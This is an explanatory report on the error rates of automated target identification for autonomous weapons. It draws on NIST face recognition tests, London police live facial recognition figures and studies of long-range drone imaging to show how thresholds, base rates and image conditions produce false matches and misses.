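# Reliability limits of automated target identification in lethal autonomous weapons

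## How a machine identifies a target and how its errors are counted

Automated target identification uses software to decide whether a person or object detected by a sensor is one that a military force intends to attack. Since 1980, United States Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks for a kill without crew input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it, as the international lawyer Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Such guns work in favourable conditions because they fire mainly at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and place. On a village road, for example, the software has to distinguish targets from many people and objects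 that look somewhat like them, and its mistakes can kill the wrong people.

Two kinds of system identify targets. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. How to define autonomous weapons has long been disputed. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition given here the "standard view", but object that it is broad enough to include landmines and arguably even attack dogs. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, both hold versions of it. Governments' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a working definition by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair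 reported in preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* on certain conventional weapons. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's session, the chair said that a weapon still falls under the working definition if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it.

### From the sensor to the strike

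The process starts with sensor data, such as a camera image or heat, movement, weight, sound or radar signals. In detection, the software marks anything that stands out from the background. Classification assigns each detected object to a kind, such as a truck, a rocket launcher or a person. Identification determines which individual it is. The next step is to judge legal status, meaning whether the law permits an attack on this person or object. The last step is engagement, the use of force. For example, a drone above a road might record a patch of warm pixels, mark it as an object, classify it as a man and match his face to a stored photograph of a militia commander. These steps do not show whether the man laid down his arms last month, which could affect whether the law permits an attack on him.

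Many weapons look for anything that fits a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a system treats as a target, without identifying what the object is. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the shape, infrared or radar signature, and speed and direction of a type of military vehicle as examples. People write the profile and the machine finds what matches it, so Sari describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates, shared between operator and system, rather than a single choice by the machine.

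A strike can therefore go wrong even if the software works perfectly, because a weapon with a bad target profile will consistently hit the wrong things. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the profile meets the legal definition of a military objective, how well the sensor picks up the relevant information, how reliably the software acts on it, and how accurately the strike lands. Published error rates for recognition software measure only part of that performance.

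Determining legal status is the hardest of these steps to automate. Under the rule of distinction, parties to an armed conflict must at all times distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may attack only the latter. But a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. In cases of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian. The ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike before they activate an autonomous weapon. Sari answers that they cannot complete this assessment then, because the duty to verify a target concerns the particular person or object, which nobody has yet identified.

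*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 study by Blanchard and Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the effects of a false identification in the two kinds of system. The error can lead directly to lethal force in an autonomous weapon, but in a decision-support system it does harm only if a person acts on it. The study also finds that forces use autonomous weapons only while carrying out a mission, whereas staff use decision support in earlier phases too, for example to draw up target lists, so an error can enter a list long before anyone fires.

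The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) explains the terms military writers use for the human role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts; with a human "on the loop", it does some things alone and a person can step in; with the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets by itself. These distinctions are less firm than they sound. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) imagine one operation in which a drone's camera recognises a wanted person and the commander of a ground unit orders the attack, and another in which the drone recognises the person and attacks on its own. They see no legal difference between the two if the commander gives the order without any further check. The two operations are also equally reliable in that case, because a commander who adds no information can't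 correct the drone's errors.

### How a face becomes a match

Face identification is the part of this chain with the best public measurements, and it shows how recognition software works in general. According to Patrick Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software first finds the face in the photograph and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, also called a template or embedding.

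A vector here is just a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. No single number stands for the nose or the chin. Developers train the network on photographs of a great many people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the software compares their lists. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

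s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the similarity score. If a face were described by only two numbers, photographs at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, and photographs at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0. Developers calculate the score in different ways and mostly keep the details private.

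The software reports a match when the similarity score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. Grother describes choosing it as a policy decision for the system's owner. The owner has to choose a separate threshold for each algorithm because their scores are on different scales. Grother gives the scores of several algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2025 returned 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high on it. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match the photographs even though it returned a higher score, 0.562.

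NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also stresses that a score is not a probability. Rosenzweig and Pacholska write of a threshold at "99% certainty", but a score of 0.99 does not mean that the match is right 99 times in 100. As an example of what a loose threshold can do, they cite an American Civil Liberties Union test that used Amazon's software to compare members of the US Congress with police mugshots and got 28 wrong matches. Amazon replied that the testers had set the threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 95% for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on what threshold any military requires for the battlefield.

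The invented scores in the table below illustrate the choice. Eight people walk past a camera, and four of them are on a watch list. The table gives each listed person's score against their own stored photograph, and each unlisted person's highest score against anyone on the list.

| Person | On the list? | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
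| A | yes | 0.91 | found | found | found |
| B | yes | 0.83 | found | found | found |
| C | yes | 0.72 | found | found | missed |
| D | yes | 0.58 | found | missed | missed |
| E | no | 0.76 | false positive | false positive | no match |
| F | no | 0.61 | false positive | no match | no match |
| G | no | 0.44 | no match | no match | no match |
| H | no | 0.30 | no match | no match | no match |

With the threshold at 0.50, the software flags everyone on the list but also two strangers. If the threshold is raised to 0.80, it flags no strangers but misses half of the list. No threshold classifies all eight people correctly, because E, a stranger, scores higher than C, who is on the list. Only a better algorithm or better pictures could correct that ordering.

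### Counting the errors

The probe is the image to be matched, and the gallery is the stored set of known people. In a one-to-one comparison, the kind that unlocks a phone, the software compares the probe with the stored record of one person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. To estimate it, NIST runs the software on many pairs of photographs of different people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because pairing a young woman with an old man, for example, would make the test too easy.

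In a one-to-many search, the software compares the probe with the whole gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowers the FPIR from two in four to zero and raises the FNIR from zero to two in four. These rates alone do not determine precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the people observed who really are targets.

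One-to-many search is the harder task, since every face in the gallery is one more chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent of one another, a gallery of N people would give

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

An error rate that is negligible for unlocking a phone can be serious for searching a long watch list. At an FMR of one in a million, about 1% of searches for people who are not in the gallery would return a false match if the gallery held 10,000 people, and about 63% would if it held a million. Real algorithms depart from the formula behind these figures, and some adjust their scores to the size of the gallery. NIST points out that FPIR also depends partly on how many people of each demographic group the gallery contains.

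A gallery is closed if everyone who might pass the camera is in it. The software then only has to pick the most similar entry, and it cannot mistake a stranger for a listed person. A gallery is open if some of the people in view are not in it, so the correct result of a search may be that nobody matches.

Identifying people on a battlefield is an extreme open-gallery case. An army may hold photographs of some enemy fighters, but its drones will also film farmers, medics, children and soldiers it has no photographs of. For most of the people filmed, the system should return no match. A closed-gallery test only searches for people who are in the gallery, so it cannot measure FPIR. A high accuracy figure from such a test leaves out the error that would put a bystander under attack.

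The appropriate threshold depends on who checks the result. For an investigation, Grother sets it at zero, so the software returns its most similar candidates in order, perhaps eight of them, for a person to review. It returns a list even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery, so the reviewer has to be able to reject every candidate. In what Grother calls "lights out" use, the system's conclusion stands without human review, and the threshold has to be high enough to make false positives rare. Decision-support software can work either way, but an autonomous weapon that identified people by their faces would always operate in "lights out" mode.

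### Why face recognition is the evidence, and where the comparison is weak

Armed forces keep most of their test results secret, so outsiders can rarely look up the miss rate of a targeting system. For face recognition, however, NIST publishes the results of tests that it runs independently of the companies that make the algorithms, on photographs that it withholds from developers. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) mainly used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. According to *Warfare*, civilian and military products rely on very similar computer vision, though the training data may differ. In some cases, civilian and military users may share the same product. Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that by early 2023 the US Department of Defense had bought face recognition software for small drones, to help them acquire targets.

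The biggest weakness of the comparison is that many weapons look for vehicles, radars or human shapes rather than particular individuals. Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that in a conventional war between states the identity of a uniformed soldier is generally irrelevant. They expect armies to use face recognition mainly for targeted killings and against members of armed groups who do not wear uniform. A face recognition benchmark gives no error rate for a weapon that targets tanks, which could be easier or harder to recognise than faces. The same trade-off between errors still applies to any system that scores sensor data against a profile and uses a threshold, because lowering the threshold to catch more real targets will also let in more false ones.

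NIST's large face datasets consist mostly of portraits, visa photographs and border-crossing pictures, and the people in them generally knew they were facing a camera. A drone will seldom get pictures that good, so I expect its error rates to be higher than those NIST reports.

 

Rosenzweig and Pacholska also warn against applying conclusions about policing to combat. Their objection concerns law and military usefulness, which do differ between the two settings. But the share of strangers an algorithm mistakes for someone on a list depends on the pictures, the gallery and the threshold, whichever body of law applies. The consequences of a false match do differ, since police officers can release a person they have stopped by mistake.

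## Face recognition accuracy in large tests and in crowds

NIST runs the largest public tests of one-to-many search. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), 51 companies and one university submitted 203 prototype algorithms as compiled software, which NIST could run but not inspect. NIST did not train or modify the algorithms. It withheld most of its photographs from the developers, because a developer who has the test photographs can tune an algorithm to score higher on them than it would on others. One set came from the internet, so developers may have unknowingly trained on some of the same photographs.

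### What NIST measures

The main gallery held police mugshots of up to 12 million people. NIST searched it with other mugshots, lower-quality webcam photographs from similar detention settings, and 90-degree side views. It also searched news and amateur photographs against one another. All of these were still pictures, but a drone mostly records video, which NIST tests separately.

An algorithm's miss rate depends on three values, so NIST writes it as FNIR(N, R, T). N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of top candidates that NIST looks at, and T is the score threshold. A search counts as a miss if the right person is not among the first R candidates or scores below T.

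For a watch list, NIST reports misses at a fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR). It first searches for people known not to be in the gallery and raises the threshold until only a chosen share of those searches, say one in 1,000, returns a match. It then searches for people who are in the gallery and counts how many the software misses at that threshold. Without a fixed FPIR, a developer could get almost any miss rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives.

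For an investigation, NIST sets the threshold to zero and looks only at the ranking. The two most accurate algorithms in the 2019 report came from NEC and Microsoft, and these were their miss rates on mugshots:

| People in gallery | Stored photographs | Right person must be | NEC | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640,000 | all of each person | in the top 50 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 12 million | all of each person | in the top 50 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
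| 12 million | all of each person | first | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| 12 million | most recent only | in the top 50 | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| 12 million | most recent only | first | 0.31% | 0.52% |

These rates are very low. The 0.04% in the first row represents 58 misses in 154,549 searches. NIST reported error rates two orders of magnitude lower than in 2010 and credited deep convolutional neural networks, a type of image-processing network that replaced older methods over that period. Making the gallery almost 19 times as large had little effect on the number of misses.

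Some of the remaining misses were caused by problems in the test data rather than by the software. NIST found clerical errors, side views among the frontal pictures, and pictures of objects other than faces. When it removed the cases that did not belong in a test of frontal portraits, NEC's miss rate in the fourth row fell from 0.25% to 0.08%. NIST (2021) later removed more such pictures from its test sets, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. Removing these pictures is fair in a test of portraits, but no one removes them from drone footage of a town, where a commander's portrait may well hang on a wall.

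The table's more serious limit is its zero threshold. At that setting every search returns candidates, so the FPIR is 100% and an autonomous weapon could not use the software this way. NIST also found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. An investigator can sort these cases out by eye, but software working alone has to either treat them as misses or accept false matches too. Software with a rank-based miss rate near 0.1% can therefore have a much higher miss rate at a strict threshold.

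NIST has updated the evaluation continuously since late 2019, and newer algorithms do better at the stricter task. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at a fixed false positive rate. In August 2026 the French-owned vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people, and in the test on visa and border photographs. These rankings don't show how often its algorithm errs.

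Side views were much harder to match to frontal photographs. In the 2019 report, only a few algorithms could do it, with an accuracy approaching that of the best algorithms of about 2010 on frontal pictures. By 2019, errors on frontal pictures had fallen about a hundredfold from that level.

### False positives in a large gallery

Enlarging the gallery hardly increases misses, but with most algorithms it increases false positives. If the false match rate (FMR) is the chance that one comparison wrongly matches a stranger, that comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, and N independent comparisons all stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the chance that at least one comparison produces a match, is therefore 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

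When the false match rate (FMR) is far smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of people on the list, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is close to N × FMR, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false positives. A 2022 supplement to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* contains both versions of the formula.

An algorithm with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. If it checks a stranger against a list of 37,000 people, the chance of a false match is about 3.6%, or one in 28. Multiplying the FMR by the length of the list gives a close approximation of 3.7%. If 10,000 people who are not on the list walk past the camera, the system will falsely match about 360 of them.

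By the same formula, the owner would need an FMR of about one in 3.7 billion to hold false matches to one stranger in 100,000 with the same list. That would mean raising the threshold a long way, which would also increase misses. Shortening the list is an easier way to reduce false matches. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) tells officers to keep watch lists as small as the operation allows, partly for this reason.

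NIST warns that a significant minority of algorithms do not follow the formula. Most one-to-many software makes N separate comparisons and sorts the scores. Some developers instead adjust the scores so that the highest ones between different people stay about as rare in a large gallery as in a small one, which keeps the FPIR constant as the gallery grows. NIST cites a SenseTime algorithm as an example of software whose FPIR grows in proportion to the gallery, and an NEC algorithm as an example of software whose FPIR stays constant. Only a trial with one-to-many searches can measure the false positive rate of software that adjusts its scores this way. A buyer who knows only the FMR from a one-to-one test can't tell which kind of software they have, and their estimate of the false positive rate for a long list could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

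### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a known FPIR does not tell an operator how far to trust a match. For that, the operator also needs the base rate. Call it b. Of all the people who pass, a share b × (1 − FNIR) are on the list and set off a match, and a share (1 − b) × FPIR are not on the list and set off a match anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b(1 − FNIR) / [b(1 − FNIR) + (1 − b)FPIR]

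This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that the software has reported a match.

Suppose a camera records 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on the list. The software misses 32% of the listed people, as can happen when pictures are taken from far away or at a bad angle, and wrongly flags 1% of the others (an FPIR of 1%). It then finds 68 listed people and wrongly flags 999 others, so about 6% of its 1,067 matches are correct.

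Most of this system's matches are false because it sees 999 strangers for each listed person. With an FPIR of 1%, someone could truthfully advertise it as right about 99% of the strangers it sees, but the strangers it wrongly matches far outnumber the listed people it correctly matches. Finding more of the listed people would barely help, because precision would be only 9% even with no misses.

The next table keeps the miss rate at 32% and gives precision for other base rates and false positive rates.

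| Listed people per 100,000 | FPIR 1% | FPIR 0.1% | FPIR 0.01% | FPIR 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.7% | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| 100 | 6% | 41% | 87% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |

If targets become ten times rarer, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) has to fall about tenfold to maintain the same precision. A system that worked well at a checkpoint where one person in 100 was a listed fighter would do badly over a market where one in 10,000 was. If nobody on the list is present, every match is false, however good the algorithm.

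### Live face recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police sets up cameras in busy streets and compares passers-by with a watch list of people who are wanted or under court-ordered conditions. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and the software raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned and attributes 962 arrests to the deployments. None of the arrests followed a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* notes that eight of the ten were black.

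Precision that year was therefore about 99.5%, compared with 6% in the example of the 100,000 people. Almost all of the difference comes from the FPIR, which was about one in 315,000 in London and one in 100 in the example. With an FPIR of 1%, the London system would have raised more than 31,000 false alerts. The base rate does not explain the difference, because the Metropolitan Police found one listed person for about every 1,500 faces, which is close to the example's one per 1,000.

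The force gets such a low rate largely by setting a strict threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026, all with a threshold of 0.64 and watch lists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. In total, the deployments produced about 2,880 alerts among an estimated 4.6 million faces, and the force marked 17 of the alerts as false. That is about one false alert per 270,000 faces, or 0.6% of alerts, so the low rate was not limited to the earlier year.

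Police also get better pictures than a drone operator does, because they have much more choice about where to put the camera, and the people walking towards it are mostly a few metres away.

The count of false alerts depends on how the police establish that an alert was false. British Transport Police, who police the railways, define a confirmed alert as one that an officer has checked by speaking to the person. The Metropolitan Police's table has a separate column for true alerts that remain unconfirmed, which contains about 50. If all 50 were mistakes, the number of false alerts in 2026 would rise from 17 to 67, or a little over 2% of the total, and precision would still be high. The table also has errors. For Bromley on 29 September, for example, it lists seven alerts but classes none as true or false. Errors on this scale are too small to change the main result, but they mean that a false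 alert rate with several zeros after the decimal point is less exact than it looks.

The Metropolitan Police also ran a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. The force says the cameras scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* objects that nobody can verify this while the full evaluation remains unpublished. The deployment table, which also comes from the force, gives a partial check. For January to March 2026, it lists one false alert in Croydon, on 9 January.

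### Two ways to state the same errors

Much of the public dispute over police face recognition arises because one side divides false alerts by all the faces that passed the camera, while the other divides them by all alerts. For the Metropolitan Police's year to September 2025, the first method gives 0.0003% and the second gives 0.5%, about 1,500 times as much.

The gap between the error rate per alert and the error rate per passer-by mattered more when the software was worse. The University of Essex studied six early trials by the Metropolitan Police and found that the system had flagged 42 people, of whom eight were correct matches. By that count, about four in five alerts were wrong. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reports that the force put its error rate at roughly one in 1,000. Both figures could be right, since 34 wrong alerts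 among 34,000 passers-by would give the force's rate. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone, or a commander deciding whether to strike, needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, because they deal only with people who set off an alert.

According to SE Londoner, the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

National guidance still measures false alerts as a share of the people who pass the camera, not as a share of all alerts. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, says this rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. At 0.1%, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 3,100 false alerts in the year to September 2025, alongside its 2,067 correct ones. A force could therefore meet the guideline even if most of its alerts were false.

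### The railway pilot

British Transport Police began their own facial recognition pilot at London railway stations on 11 February 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and took the figures from the newspaper *Metro*. In August the force moved some of the cameras into Underground stations and extended the pilot to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by the end of September the pilot had scanned over 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

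The railway system's precision in June was therefore zero, but probably not because the railway police had bought worse software. British Transport Police use NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm, for which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had commissioned independent tests. In their answers to common questions, British Transport Police give the same threshold of 0.64 and cite the Metropolitan Police's live results as evidence of accuracy. One false alert in 330,000 faces is also almost exactly the rate on London's streets. However, a single event is weak evidence, statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 60,000 to one in 13 million.

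The number of correct alerts differed. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of one per 1,500 faces, 330,000 faces should have produced more than 200 correct alerts, but there were none. This suggests, at the 95% confidence level, that the system could recognise a listed person at most about once per 110,000 faces, or about one-seventieth of the police's rate in the streets.

The length of the list accounts for some of this. British Transport Police describe typical lists of several hundred to a few thousand people. During the pilot they included only people they were seeking and whose custody photographs they held, so a man wanted by the Metropolitan Police could walk through Euston station without triggering an alert. A list of 2,000 names would be about a ninth as long as the Metropolitan Police's, which leaves a further factor of about eight to explain. Location is a likely reason. The Metropolitan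 Police mostly put their cameras in high-crime high streets, where wanted people may live or shop. A London terminus draws travellers from across the country, few of whom have any reason to be on a list of railway offenders.

The pilot produced too few errors to reveal much about the gallery formula. If false alerts grow in proportion to the list, the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rate implies about 0.14 false alerts by June for a list of 2,000 names. If the software keeps its FPIR constant, as NIST found for one NEC algorithm, the expected number is 1.2. There was one false alert, which fits the second assumption better but does not rule out the first.

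The railway result is the more worrying of the two for a targeting system. The operators had an algorithm with an excellent record elsewhere, used the same strict threshold and got about the same low false positive rate. Their only alert was still wrong, because the people they were looking for were hardly ever there. An armed force hunting a few dozen commanders in a city of a million could have the same problem, and could not foresee it from its record in an earlier campaign where targets were common.

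### Listed people who pass unnoticed

The record on the railways may also be empty because listed people did walk past and the software missed them. Deployment records cannot show whether this happened, because a miss, unlike an alert, leaves no entry to check, and the system immediately deletes the images and biometric data of everyone who sets off no alert. British Transport Police keep the camera footage for 31 days, but somebody would have to search it again to find a listed person whom the software had missed.

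The Metropolitan Police's much better numbers have the same gap. The force had 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025. If the software missed 10% of the listed people who passed, it missed about 230 people. If it missed 32%, it missed about 970. The published table would be the same in either case. The strict threshold that keeps false alerts rare also makes misses more likely, so a near-perfect precision figure is not evidence of a low miss rate.

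The only way to measure misses in the field is to deliberately send people on the watchlist past the camera. British Transport Police do this with volunteer officers and staff, whom they put on a test list called a Blue Watchlist. The volunteers walk through the area the camera covers, and the force divides the number of correct alerts by the number of passes to get the "true recognition rate". If ten volunteers each pass once and the system recognises nine, the rate is 90%, which corresponds to an FNIR of 10%.

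Such a test probably overstates the system's accuracy, because volunteers have no reason to look away or cover their faces. A wanted person who sees the warning signs may do either, or take another route. A custody picture may also be many years old, and NIST found that ageing was one of the main causes of the remaining misses in its own tests.

The volunteers walk through at the start of a deployment and the crowd may thicken afterwards, so a miss rate measured in a quiet quarter of an hour may be too low for the rush hour that follows. According to the railway force's policy, a busier scene can cause both more misses and more false alerts. A typical two-megapixel camera can handle at most three or four people side by side, and people in front hide those behind them. If too many faces appear at once, the software may skip frames of video to catch up and miss anyone whose face was visible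 only in those frames.

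## How distance, angle and unfamiliar conditions raise errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a drone's pictures will often be unlike those in any published test. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch as increasingly common. Because test data may not resemble the intended use, it is hard to tell whether a better test score means better results in the field.

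The images a system processes in use can differ from those it was tested on, even when they show the same people. An army might test its software on photographs taken at a checkpoint, then run it on drone footage of the same villagers filmed through dust from 300 metres away.

Matches can become less reliable when the mix of people changes, even with the same camera. If soldiers move a checkpoint from a road that fighters use to a road full of refugees, the base rate of fighters falls and most matches may be false. Error rates also depend on people's age, sex and origin. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* reports that the volunteers in two data collections for BRIAR, a US government programme on long-range recognition, overwhelmingly gave their race as white. Error rates measured on those volunteers might not hold in Yemen or Mali.

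The signs that identify a fighter can also change. Suppose software learned to mark men with handheld radios as fighters when only fighters carried them. If the phone network then fails and shopkeepers buy the same radios, the software would mark them as fighters too. A watch list can become outdated in the same way, because the software can correctly match a commander's face a week after he surrendered. A better algorithm or camera would not prevent these errors.

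In *TransFIRA+*, Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change in images alone can affect face recognition. They ran two face recognition networks on a set of web photographs and video and on BRIAR's long-range video. One network was trained on web photographs and the other on BRIAR footage. The table gives the share of true matches each network accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million.

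| Network learned from | Tested on web images | Tested on long-range video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web photographs | 78.8% | 8.5% |
| Long-range video | 24.4% | 75.0% |

The networks also differ in design, but a better design could not explain why each one is more accurate on the kind of image it learned from. Much of the loss in accuracy appears only at strict settings, which a weapon would need. At a looser false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, the network that learned from long-range video accepted 96.8% of true matches among the web images, almost as many as the other network.

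### What distance, air and movement do to a face

A face twice as far away is half as many pixels wide and high. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors from up to 100 metres. With an ordinary lens at 100 metres, the average face was 18 pixels wide and 22 high, with 4 pixels between the pupils. People's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so each pixel covered about 16 millimetres, more than the width of an iris. A zoom lens at the same distance put 55 pixels between the pupils.

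A camera that watches a whole city can't also see faces well, because zooming in narrows its view. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu et al., 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, a US drone system with 368 cameras that could watch a 10 by 10 kilometre area from an altitude of 7 kilometres. It could pick out an object about 15 centimetres wide, roughly the width of a face. An analyst could use it to follow a person across the city, but the person's face would be about one pixel.

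Air turbulence distorts images of distant faces, and this is hard to overcome with a better lens. Warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts, so each pocket of air between the camera and the face acts as a weak, moving lens. The pockets displace and blur small parts of the image of the face, differently in each frame, and the distortion builds up over distance. A longer lens magnifies the distortion along with the face.

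At a given height, a drone can get closer to a face only by viewing it from a steeper angle. A drone 100 metres up has to stay about 390 metres away to view a face from no more than 15° above horizontal. At 45° it can come within about 140 metres, but the brow and hair then hide more of the face, and a cap may hide most of it. The stored photograph usually shows the person from the front, so the software has to compare two quite different views.

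Movement during the exposure blurs the image. Someone walking sideways at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 millimetres in a hundredth of a second. That is less than one pixel with the ordinary lens in the *GaitFace* recordings, but about 12 pixels with the zoom lens. The drone's own movement also causes blur. If the camera turns by a hundredth of a degree during the exposure, the image of a face 300 metres away shifts by the equivalent of about 5 centimetres, most of the distance between the eyes.

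Finally, a drone usually has to compress its video to send it by radio. Compression divides each frame into blocks and discards much of the fine detail in each. If the blocks are 8 pixels wide, a face 18 pixels wide spans little more than two of them, so compression may remove most of the detail that distinguishes it from other faces.

The network still turns the damaged picture into a template, but the template depends less on who the person is. Komaty and colleagues show this with volunteers who walked towards a camera from 100 metres away to within about 3 metres. As the volunteers approached, their similarity scores against their own stored pictures rose steadily. At the far end, these scores overlapped heavily with the scores between different people, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

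With a zoom lens, the four networks that Komaty and colleagues tested missed between 0.4% and 2.5% of true matches at 100 metres, depending on the network and settings. Without the lens, the best networks missed about 20% from ground level, even after combining 40 frames of each person. From a third-floor window, the networks did little better than chance. At the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common, both rates were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

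The third-floor result is puzzling. A camera 10 metres up and 100 metres away looks down by only about 6°, so the angle can hardly explain it. Komaty and colleagues attribute the failure to lost resolution, but they report the same average face size for the third-floor and ground-level cameras. The tests were one-to-one comparisons, which are easier than searching a watch list.

### NIST's tests on video

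NIST's Face in Video Evaluation 2024 tested one-to-many search on video. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*). The probes were short clips showing one or more people, and the gallery consisted mostly of still photographs. NIST ran the software on a single processor core and allowed it 1.5 seconds per frame for each person, which limited the computing available to compensate for poor images.

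A clip contains many frames, and the software needs only one good match. It may lose track of a person and then detect them again as someone new, so one person can produce several searches. NIST counts a miss only if none of those searches finds the right person above the threshold. If the person is not in the gallery, a match in any search counts as a false positive, so a long clip also gives the software more chances to match a stranger wrongly.

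NIST reused footage from its 2015 evaluation to measure progress. The table gives the miss rate of each year's best algorithm, rounded to whole percentages.

| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
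| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television news | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Software missed almost half the people in the luggage footage in 2015 but was nearly perfect on it nine years later. The television footage remained difficult because the people in it often faced sideways and their gallery photographs were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. The table gives false positives as total counts rather than rates because NIST did not know how many people appeared in the 2015 footage, so its rows are hard to compare.

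For 2024, NIST added footage from 300, 650 and 1,000 metres, some of it filmed through strong turbulence. The software searched a gallery of 48,000 people at a false positive identification rate of 1%. Hom and colleagues conclude that recognition is possible at 300 metres even in high turbulence, but accuracy falls significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Accuracy also varied widely between algorithms. The people in this footage cooperated and the cameras had long lenses, so 300 metres is not a reliable distance for identifying people who don't cooperate.

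Hom and colleagues expected NIST to publish a full report in mid-2025, but NIST's project page, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), still listed no final report in May 2026.

### Long-range and drone video in the BRIAR programme

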